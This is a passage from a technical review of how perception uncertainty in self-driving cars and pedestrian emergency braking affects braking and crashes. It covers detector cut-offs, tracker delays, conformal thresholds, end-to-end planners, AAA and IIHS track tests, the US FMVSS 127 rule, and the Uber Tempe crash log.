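The multiplication also assumes that the sensors fail independently. If they fail for the same reason, such as heavy snow, the second sensor adds little evidence, and the true probability may be close to that of one sensor alone. The same applies to successive frames from one camera. Beemelmanns and colleagues warn that miscalibrated scores can also raise the risk when one vehicle sends them to another.

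### From the cut-off to the brakes

The planner can apply its braking threshold only to objects that the detector passes on. If the detector drops every box scoring below 0.3, the planner never receives a possible pedestrian with a score of 0.12, even though that score is above its braking threshold of 0.05. The detector's cut-off of 0.3 then becomes the effective braking threshold. Average precision doesn't help in choosing this cut-off because, as Kuzucu and colleagues point out, average precision is highest with no cut-off.

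Even if the pedestrian's score rises above the cut-off, the tracker may still wait for several detections. Waiting for five frames at ten frames a second takes about half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 10 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 29 metres to stop. A car that should have started braking 29 metres from the pedestrian now has 19 metres left and reaches the pedestrian at 43 km/h. To stop in time, it would have to brake at almost 11 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road. From 50 metres away, the same delay only raises the necessary braking from 4 to 5 m/s².

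Scores near the cut-off can cause much longer delays. If each frame has a 90% chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, a tracker that requires five detections in a row takes 6.9 frames on average to confirm an object. At 60%, it takes almost 30 frames, or three seconds. A tracker that allows gaps would be faster but would also confirm more false objects.

An object can also disappear from the car's perception after the tracker has confirmed it. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated this by making the vehicle ahead disappear briefly. When it disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the returning vehicle as new. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of the runs in which it was following another vehicle on a highway. In stop-and-go traffic the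 car had fewer crashes, but it came within one metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

A changed label can have a similar effect if the tracker also discards the object's history, as Uber's software did before the Tempe crash. The path predictor then has to start again with the new class and no measured motion. By the time it has a usable prediction, braking gently may no longer be enough.

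### Uncertainty in the predicted path

Suppose a figure at the roadside is equally likely to be a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s or a cyclist riding at 5 m/s. In two seconds the pedestrian would move 3 metres and the cyclist 10. A predictor that receives only the label "pedestrian" leaves out the cyclist's path. Averaging the two distances gives 6.5 metres, where neither would be at that time. A predictor that receives both class probabilities can predict both paths and weight each by its probability.

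Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two path predictors of nearly the same design. Trajectron++ receives each road user's motion, and HAICU also receives each road user's class probabilities. On recorded traffic data that includes these probabilities, HAICU's best of five predicted paths was off by an average of 0.63 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++.

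They then connected both predictors to the same planner in nuPlan, a simulator based on real drives. The tests were closed-loop, meaning each decision affects where the car is at the next step. An open-loop test puts the car back in its recorded position every time, so the effects of a bad plan can't build up. When the car planned eight seconds ahead, its overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU, 0.55 with Trajectron++, and 0.72 with the simple assumption that everyone keeps moving at their current velocity.

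The nuPlan comparison is weaker evidence for passing on class probabilities than it seems, because nuPlan doesn't contain any. HAICU was therefore tested without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. At eight seconds both had a calibration error of 0.13, but HAICU gave more probability to the paths that road users actually took. The results better support Shah and colleagues' conclusion that a planner of this kind depends more on the whole predicted distribution than on the accuracy of the single best path.

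The planner keeps the car out of any area where the probability that another vehicle will be there exceeds a set limit. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of half a metre in every direction, a circle with a 95% chance of containing the vehicle's centre has a radius of 1.2 metres. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the radius, and the car may then have to wait on a narrow street. Shah and colleagues tested how this uncertainty affects driving by multiplying HAICU's predicted variance by factors from 1/4 to 5. The driving score was 0.77 at a factor of 1/3, 0.73 with no change and 0.64 at a factor of 5, so the unscaled variance had apparently made the car too cautious. At a factor of 1/4 the car made more progress, but the average time to a possible collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Scaling the predictions of Trajectron++ had no consistent effect on safety or progress.

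Too much uncertainty about an object's position can also make a planner accept a path it would otherwise reject. Suppose a planner accepts any path with a collision probability below 5%, and its path is 2 metres wide. If a small object is equally likely to be anywhere in a strip 4 metres wide that includes the path, the probability that it is in the path is 50%. If greater uncertainty widens the strip to 80 metres, the probability falls to 2.5% and the planner accepts the path. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) calls this probability dilution. It also notes that planners are more often too cautious, with far fewer collisions than their stated risk limits allow, and that nobody has systematically checked planners' collision probabilities against closed-loop results.

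Small improvements in calibration may not change how a car drives. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, a 2026 study of planning among pedestrians, found that plans succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence was close to the observed frequencies. Neither modest reductions in calibration error nor a lower average position error alone made a noticeable difference.

### Grading detections by their effect on the plan

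Average precision counts a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane the same as a missed car 10 metres ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed comparing the plans a planner makes from the detected objects with those it makes from the true ones, so that errors that don't change the plan don't affect the score. When people without special training judged which of two sets of detections was worse, they agreed with this measure significantly more often than with the usual ones.

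However, the score depends on the planner, so *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing scores only if they come from the same planner. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), 73% to 96% of the harm from perception errors was excessive braking when the controller could only brake. When the controller also planned a path, almost all of the harm was collisions and passing too close to objects. Researchers also choose the weights given to each kind of harm, as they do F and M.

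Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, avoid using a planner and calculate the braking that each error would require. For a false object, they calculate the deceleration as

(difference in speed)² / (2 × (distance − difference in speed × reaction time))

A car driving at 8 m/s towards a stationary false object 25 metres away, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, would have to decelerate at 8² / (2 × (25 − 8 × 0.3)) = 64 / 45.2, or 1.4 m/s², to stop before reaching it. The speed lost to a false object is the average deceleration multiplied by the time the object lasts. One false object in a public dataset lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. For a missed object, the measure is the hardest braking needed at any moment while the object is missing.

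Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the limits that Kaul and colleagues set for serious ones. The number of errors could also be misleading. On nuScenes, the system CenterPoint reported more false cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but its false cars caused a third less total speed loss because they disappeared sooner. A third system, BEVFusion, reported only 3,440 false cars but missed more real cars than any other system.

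All three systems used a confidence cut-off of 0.1, which may suit some better than others. The calculation also does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require hard braking were not in the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for finding errors worth investigating, but not for judging whether a system is safe.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, examine where an unseen object would change the car's action. Their controller calculates the deceleration needed to stop before any object in the car's path. It slows the car if the required deceleration is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car therefore slows for a stationary object within 50 metres and brakes hard within 14. The software places imaginary objects at different distances to find where the controller would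 react. It then runs the detector at high resolution only on those parts of the image and on objects the car is already braking for.

Pham Cong and colleagues started from a low-resolution detector that used a ninth of the pixels of the full version. The controller chose the same action with both detectors on 79% to 93% of frames in three datasets, though agreement is easy on most frames because they require no braking. When the researchers kept the low resolution but improved the estimates of distance and approach speed, agreement rose to between 91% and 97%. Most of the disagreements therefore came from wrong positions and speeds, which a perfect class score would not have corrected.

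With the full version, the car made many wrong braking decisions. Between 34% and 71% of its braking episodes were necessary, depending on the dataset, and it braked in 52% to 82% of the episodes that required it. The detector had learned from everyday photographs and used a single front camera, so a production car should do better. Looking only at the relevant areas raised the share of necessary braking to between 44% and 77%, but the car missed slightly more of the episodes that required braking.

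### Simulated drives with imperfect detections

A complete simulated drive shows whether later frames make up for an error. Pham Cong and colleagues ran their controller on 155 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, three times each. The car braked hard without need about 4.0 times per drive with the full-resolution detector and 3.1 times with the selective method. Preventable collisions fell from 1.1% to 0.4% of drives, but this was only a drop from about five collisions to two.

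Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested how detection accuracy affects driving on a route recorded in a city centre. They ran three public camera detectors, first as released and then corrected for the new car's cameras and frame rate. Each detector supplied objects to two planners in 16-second simulated drives. One planner, PDM-Closed, chooses among candidate paths by fixed rules, and the other, Diffusion Planner, is a neural network.

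| Objects supplied by | Vehicle mAP | Rule-based planner: success | Rule-based planner: at-fault collisions | Neural planner: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| A, as released | 2.9% | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% |
| A, corrected | 45.0% | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% |
| B, as released | 34.6% | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% |
| B, corrected | 44.6% | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% |
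| C, as released | 20.4% | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% |
| C, corrected | 40.5% | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% |

Better detection helped the rule-based planner, but even with the best detector it had almost twice as many collisions as it did when given the true objects. A detector's mAP was only loosely related to how well the planner drove. With detector A, the planner succeeded in 71.4% of drives even though the detector's mAP was near zero, perhaps because many drives didn't depend on other vehicles or because badly placed boxes were good enough. After correction, detector A had the highest mAP, but the planner had the fewest collisions with detector C.

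The neural planner did better with four of the six sets of detections than with the true objects. The planner's own mistakes were evidently large enough to hide the effect of detection errors. A team that tested its detector only with this planner could conclude that detection accuracy hardly matters.

### Guarantees on the share of missed objects

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Taylor and colleagues use one called conformal risk control. For each of n labelled images, they calculate the share of objects missed at a given confidence threshold, and average these shares to get R. They then use the highest threshold for which

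(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted miss rate. For α = 20% and 100 images, R can be at most 19.2%. With only ten images it can be at most 12%, because a small sample may have been unusually easy. For a new image from the same source, the expected share of missed objects is then at most 20%, however badly calibrated the scores are.

The guarantee is an average over images, so a detector can meet it and still miss far more than 20% of the objects in difficult images. If 11% to 18% of objects have no box at any usable score, as Taylor and colleagues found, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 10%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

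The most serious restriction is that the labelled images and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A drive into fog breaks this condition because one foggy image follows another. A threshold that engineers tune once therefore doesn't keep its intended miss rate when conditions change. In the tests described earlier, a single threshold for all weather missed more than the permitted 20% of objects in fog in 98% of 200 random divisions of the data. The threshold from clear days missed too many objects at night.

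Separate thresholds for each kind of weather restored the guarantee. Taylor and colleagues plan to calibrate λ the same way, which would combine a cost-based rule with a limit on missed objects. They have not yet tested this.

Other conformal methods return a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. A planner can prepare for every class in the set. A 2024 method in the review by Taylor and colleagues needed an average of 6.2 classes per road user to reach 90%. It shortened these sets by replacing the classes with a broader one that covered them all. The sets apply only to objects the detector has found.

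### Networks that turn sensor data directly into a path

An end-to-end driving network takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. It doesn't have to compute a probability for "pedestrian", so it may have no score to compare with F/(F + M). The balance between needless braking and misses comes from the example drives and rewards used in training. If the network also outputs labelled boxes, as Tesla's does, engineers can calibrate the boxes' scores, but the path doesn't necessarily depend on them.

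*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests a driving model that also reasons in words. In matched pairs of scenes from CARLA, the model's internal values indicated almost perfectly whether a hazard was present (AUROC 99.8%), but its planned path intruded on the hazard in every scene tested at 8 to 12 metres. The network can therefore compute the information needed to brake without using it to choose the path, and a test of its detection output alone could miss this fault. In a closed-loop test with 38 scenes, another car either drove on or stopped in the way. The model hit the stopped car in 16 of the 38 scenes, and in 13 of the 24 where only braking could prevent a collision. With added guidance from the researchers, it hit none of those 24.

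*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that before near-collisions, driving models responded too late to the relevant vehicle. Replacing their wrong internal predictions of its movement with correct ones often improved the planned path. The models also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles from the scene, which should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely on traffic that was irrelevant to the right decision.

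Zhu and colleagues tested 14 public planners on their city recording. The best scored 0.782, compared with 0.913 for the human driver and 0.880 for the rule-based PDM-Closed. Nine of 13 planners would have driven into the stopped car ahead in at least half of the frames in which the vehicle was waiting in a queue. If PDM-Closed received the true objects, as is usual in such benchmarks, the comparison with it is weak evidence about the value of explicit objects.

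In the same study, further training raised one planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809 but lowered its closed-loop success rate from 82.2% to 78.1%, and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The open-loop score was based on each planned path as a whole, but the car followed only the first half-second of a path before planning again. The planner had learned to start each path slightly too fast, and the excess speed built up from one plan to the next. Training on the paths the car actually drove raised the success rate to 95.2%.

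Zhu and colleagues also found that a planner trained on human drives could brake because its acceleration input showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. Such a planner performs well on recordings but may fail when it has to detect the hazard itself. They reduced the planner's reliance on the acceleration input by hiding or distorting it during training.

Supporters of listing objects explicitly can point to such cases. With the list, engineers can measure missed pedestrians, calibrate the scores, set a braking threshold based on a stated judgment of how serious each kind of error is, and add a separate check that rejects any path through an occupied place. When something goes wrong, they can see whether the detector, the tracker or the planner failed.

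The argument against using a list of boxes is that it discards information. A box doesn't show that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, and an object with no class may not get a box. Engineers also have to choose each cut-off and waiting time by hand, and an early mistake limits what every later stage can do. An end-to-end network can in principle learn which details matter for driving, but the tests show that it can also learn the wrong ones. Waymo's design passes on both labelled objects and unlabelled features, and checks the path separately. This keeps some of the advantages of each approach, although the objects and the path may both contain the same error if they come from the same early layers.

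### What simulation cannot show

A simulated crash can result from how the simulator draws the scene. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same camera-based planner on the same scenes with two ways of drawing the other vehicles. The planner avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one and 63.0% with the other. Neither figure measures how often the planner would crash on a real road.

Zhu and colleagues checked their simulated images more directly. Replacing real frames with simulated ones moved the end of a four-second plan by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop stayed the same in 99.0% of frames. But the other road users in their closed-loop tests follow recorded paths, so they don't brake when the car cuts in or step back when it fails to slow down. A simulated collision might therefore not have happened in real traffic, and a real driver might have caused a collision that isn't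 in the recording.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports that some researchers consider realistic images unnecessary if the simulator adds detection errors at the right frequencies. This allows many more tests, but someone must first measure those frequencies, including how long errors last and whether two sensors fail together. The measurements are least reliable for rare objects and conditions. If a simulator gives each frame an independent 10% chance of missing a pedestrian, five misses in a row occur in one of every 100,000 five-frame sequences. But if a dark coat causes a miss in every frame, the same 10% average can mean that one pedestrian in ten goes undetected in every frame.

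## Track tests of pedestrian braking in complete cars

Track tests use a production car with its own sensors, software and brakes. In each run, the car approaches a soft dummy at a fixed speed, and the driver doesn't brake. Researchers vary the speed, the light, and the dummy's size, clothing and path. They record whether the car avoids the dummy and, if not, how fast it is going when it hits.

These tests used ordinary cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance system that usually relies on a forward camera, often with radar. A robotaxi has more sensors and controls the whole drive, so it can slow down long before an emergency. In an ordinary car, an attentive driver can make up for a missed detection, which lowers M in the earlier braking formula and justifies a higher braking threshold than in a robotaxi. The results therefore don't show how often a robotaxi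 would hit a pedestrian.

### What a test run measures

Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 5.7 metres to stop from 20 mph (32 km/h) and 12.8 metres from 30 mph (48 km/h). It must therefore start braking 0.64 seconds before the expected impact at the lower speed and 0.96 seconds before it at the higher one. If the dummy walks at 1.4 m/s and the impact point is 45 centimetres inside the edge of the car's path, the dummy is still about 45 centimetres outside the path when braking must start at 20 mph, and about 90 centimetres outside it at 30 mph. Even with a perfect class score, the software must also predict that the dummy will step into the path.

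A collision can result from an error at any stage from the detector to the braking rule. The researchers normally don't see each stage's output, so they can't separate the classifier's errors from those of the other stages. The dashboard warning is one of the few clues to what happened inside the system.

Impact speed matters as well as whether the car avoids a collision, because a car that hits the dummy at half its original speed has a quarter of its original kinetic energy.

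### The AAA tests of 2019 and 2025

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, all from the 2019 model year. The table shows the results from AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019).

| Situation | 20 mph (32 km/h) | 25 mph (40 km/h) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
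| Adult crossing by day | Avoided in 40% of runs | – | One car avoided the dummy, in 2 of 5 runs |
| Child emerging from between parked cars | Hit in 89% of runs | – | No car avoided the dummy |
| Two adults standing beside the road | Hit in 80% of runs | – | One car avoided the dummy, in 1 of 5 runs |
| Adult crossing at night | – | Systems ineffective | – |

In another test, an adult dummy crossed just after the car had turned right. None of the cars avoided it or slowed down. At night, none of the systems detected or reacted to the adult dummy, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems 'Perform Inconsistently'*.

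The daytime failures were different because the systems had detected a hazard even when the car hit the dummy. In the 20 mph runs with a crossing adult, every car displayed a collision warning every time, according to AAA's full report, yet 60% of the runs ended in a collision. In 35% of the runs, the car hit the dummy after slowing by an average of only 4.4 mph (7 km/h). Late detection, slow confirmation or a cautious braking rule could explain this.

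AAA repeated the night test in 2025 with four cars, which were newer versions of the earlier models, according to 105.9 The Brew's *AAA Tests Automatic Braking Technology* (2025). The cars were from the 2024 and 2025 model years and were again tested at 25 mph (AAA, 2025). AAA used the same night procedure as in 2019 so that the results could be compared (AAA, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*, 2025). The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, compared with none in 2019 (AAA, *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers*, 2025).

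This is a large improvement, so the 2019 night results are a poor guide to new cars. The cars still collided in four runs out of ten, even at a moderate speed and with a single adult crossing at a right angle. Four models are also too few to represent the cars on sale.

### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested whether clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see also helps automatic braking (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The tests used three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk, which crossed from the near side in some runs and from the far side in others.

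The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. Strips in these places help people recognise a walking human from the movement of the limbs. The street lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US highway agency recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. The cars used low beams, except in extra runs with high beams and a dummy in black.

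The Subaru hit the dummy only once, in a run where the dummy wore the strips. The Honda hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The table shows how much the Honda and Mazda slowed on average before reaching the dummy. A value of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% |
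| Black, 20 lux | Some reduction | 84% |
| White, 10 or 20 lux | More than 40% | About 34% |
| Reflective jacket, any street lighting | 0% | 53% to 62% |
| Reflective strips, any street lighting | 0% | 0% |

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen the strips as a segmented shape instead of a complete human form, but they did not have the detectors' outputs. They treat the work as a case study, with up to three runs per condition and no statistical tests.

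Even so, the Mazda results are good evidence that appearance alone can prevent braking. At 20 lux, adding the strips cut the average slowdown from 84% to zero, with the car's approach speed and the dummy's path unchanged. Low light cannot explain the difference, because the strips made parts of the dummy brighter.

It is less certain that the unfamiliar appearance caused the classifier to fail. The reflective strips send light from the headlights back towards the car, so they may be far brighter than everything around them. If the camera shortened its exposure, as it may in glare, the black clothing between the strips could disappear from the image.

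The trials with the jacket partly test this explanation. The jacket reflects light from a larger area than the strips, so it should disturb the exposure at least as much. But on the unlit road the Mazda slowed by 53% for the jacket and only 30% for plain black clothing. Exposure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Mazda's failure with the strips. The Honda did not respond to the jacket or the strips, so its results fit both explanations.

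A third possibility is that the manufacturer set the software to ignore small, very bright shapes. Road signs, traffic cones and marker posts also carry reflective material, and a system that braked for all of them would be unusable. Such a filter could also remove a pedestrian whom the detector had recognised. Telling these causes apart would require the raw camera images and the detector's scores from each run.

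Two of the three cars had radar, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips had it. The strips hardly change what a radar receives, which suggests that the radar could not trigger the brakes without confirmation from the camera. The Subaru uses a pair of cameras. Such a system can measure the distance to a solid object by comparing the two views, without classifying the object. This may have helped the Subaru, but the study did not test whether it did.

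Road workers' clothing usually has reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether that would cause the same problem. AAA's 2025 tests included such clothing, from the most visible class in the US standard. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, AASHTO Journal reports. The problem can therefore occur with fluorescent as well as black clothing, but it doesn't affect every car.

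### Safety ratings and crashes on real roads

Safety ratings give manufacturers a reason to improve pedestrian braking. IIHS's *P-AEB Test Protocol* (2019) includes an adult crossing the road and a child emerging from behind an obstruction. IIHS ratings now emphasise performance at night, and manufacturers are responding, according to Zino in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, also tests pedestrian braking by day and at night. It converts the results into points and combines them with other tests, so a car's star rating doesn't show how often the car hit the dummy.

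Earlier IIHS tests, which Kidd and Spivey summarise, compared braking by day and at night. At night with low beams, cars braked later and slowed less for an adult dummy than they did by day. With high beams, they performed about as well as in daylight, which suggests that too little light on the pedestrian causes much of the worse braking at night. The low-beam results agree with the detector studies, in which networks also missed more people at night.

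The best evidence from real roads is a 2022 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, which found that pedestrian braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that the effect was negligible on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey specify that the benefit was absent in darkness without street lighting.

The 27% cannot be compared directly with avoidance rates on a track. Drivers on the road often brake or steer without the system's help, so it affects only some encounters, and a crash at a much lower speed still counts as a crash. The figure also doesn't imply 27% fewer deaths. About half of pedestrian injuries in the United States but 77% of deaths happen in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). These figures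 include lit streets, where the systems may still help.

The study dates from 2022, so it covers none of the newer cars that did better in AAA's night tests. Those cars' crash records could show whether the improvement on the track also prevents crashes on unlit roads.

### The US braking rule

NHTSA finalized Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded. The system must brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h, and the car must avoid all contact with the pedestrian dummy in the prescribed tests, in daylight and darkness. Other tests check that the car doesn't brake without cause.

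Avoiding the dummy in every run is a much stricter requirement than avoiding it in most runs. A car that avoids the dummy in 95% of runs has only about a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a collision, assuming the runs are independent.

NHTSA gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones a year longer. It expected most cars to need only better software and about 5% to need an added radar. It also estimated that the rule, which covers collisions with vehicles ahead as well as with pedestrians, would save at least 362 lives a year.

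Carmakers objected, and in November 2024 NHTSA made small corrections, including one to the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, but denied their other requests. The industry's trade association went to court in January 2025, and the court has kept the case on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main date from 2029 to 1 September 2031 and the date for small manufacturers to 2032. NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, calls this an extension, but the proposal is open to public comment and the 2029 date still applies unless NHTSA adopts the change. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In its notice, quoted in the trucking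 magazine Land Line, the agency says it is uncertain whether the fleet can comply in time.

NHTSA had been more optimistic in 2024, when it wrote that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid the dummy. That statement did not specify darkness, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with AAA's night results from 2019. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and a danger to road users. The test results support NHTSA's claim that current systems are not good enough, but they don't show whether manufacturers need until 2031 or would improve faster under the earlier deadline.

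### Tuning to the dummy

Testing organisations use dummies built to common specifications for size, appearance and radar reflection. This makes results comparable, but it also lets a manufacturer train and adjust its system on the same kind of dummy used to rate it. Kidd and Spivey warn that standardised dummies may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real roads, and recommend testing with more kinds of clothing.

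Their own results fit this concern, since the two cars that failed with the reflective strips could brake for a dummy in plain black clothing under some lighting. But a network trained on real street scenes with few people in reflective strips could fail in the same way, even if nobody had tuned it to a dummy. *Re-evaluating Automatic Emergency Braking*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the systems prevent real crashes but could improve in situations that safety tests don't cover. This could be because manufacturers worked mainly on the tested situations, or because the untested ones are harder.

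Some evidence counts against this. IIHS published its protocol with the child dummy in February 2019, and in AAA's tests that year the cars still hit a child dummy in 89% of runs at 20 mph. Publishing the protocol was evidently not enough to produce good results, although engineers had probably done most of the design work on those cars before it appeared. The 27% reduction in crashes also shows that the systems respond to real pedestrians, not only to dummies.

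A test organisation could measure the effect of tuning by adding clothing, body shapes and walking paths that it hasn't announced. If a car did well with the standard dummy but much worse with equally visible new ones, its rating would overstate how well it protects real pedestrians, whether or not the manufacturer had tuned it on purpose.

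## Crash investigations, recalls and defect inquiries

Track tests show whether a car brakes, but researchers rarely learn how its software classified the dummy. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes obtain the car's logs. The most detailed public example comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a woman on 18 March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels and predicted paths that the software gave her in the last six seconds before impact.

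### The Tempe crash, label by label

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, which used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
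| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
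| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. The software discarded the earlier positions whenever the object's class changed. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

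The software also mispredicted the woman's path when its label was stable. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had kept the label "vehicle" long enough to have a short history again, but it predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. It made the same mistake with "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s would cover 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, so her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, whatever label the software gave her.

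At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so and identified an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

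When the second was over, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that situation, the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking fully to lessen the impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

### When the car could still have stopped

The system limited deceleration to 7 m/s². A car's stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 2.6 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 19.9 m/s, so it needed 19.9² / 14, or 28 metres, to stop. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact, so it could have stopped more than 20 metres short of it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed 27 metres to stop but was 22 metres away.

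This calculation assumes that braking reaches 7 m/s² immediately. Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. With this limit, the car would have needed 42 metres to stop if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, still less than 50 metres. The limit matters much more for braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact. The table shows the impact speeds calculated from the logged data for braking from that moment.

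| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the woman's position |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s² per second (limits at the time) | 56 km/h |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² per second (Uber's later limit) | 37 km/h |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 28 km/h |
| 9 m/s² immediately | The car just stops in time |

The last row uses the Tempe police's estimate of the deceleration the SUV could achieve on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. At 28 km/h, it would have had a fifth of the kinetic energy it had at 63 km/h.

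Volvo simulated how the SUV's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the car would have missed her without having to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are the best case for Volvo's system.

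### What the Tempe log leaves open

The log contains only the label the software chose, and the NTSB published no class probabilities. The scores might have been almost equal, say 0.35 for "vehicle", 0.33 for "other" and 0.32 for "bicycle". A slight change in the measurements would then change the label, and a planner that received all three scores could allow for several kinds of movement. The published sequence also fits scores that jumped from 0.95 for one class to 0.95 for another, which would have given the planner no sign that the classification was uncertain.

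The crash is also weak evidence about camera networks, because radar produced the first logged label and lidar produced the others. The woman becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in one of the videos.

It is also unclear whether her appearance caused the wrong labels. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This suggests that a rule about location played a part. A consistent pedestrian label would probably have helped, since the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed as long as the label did not change.

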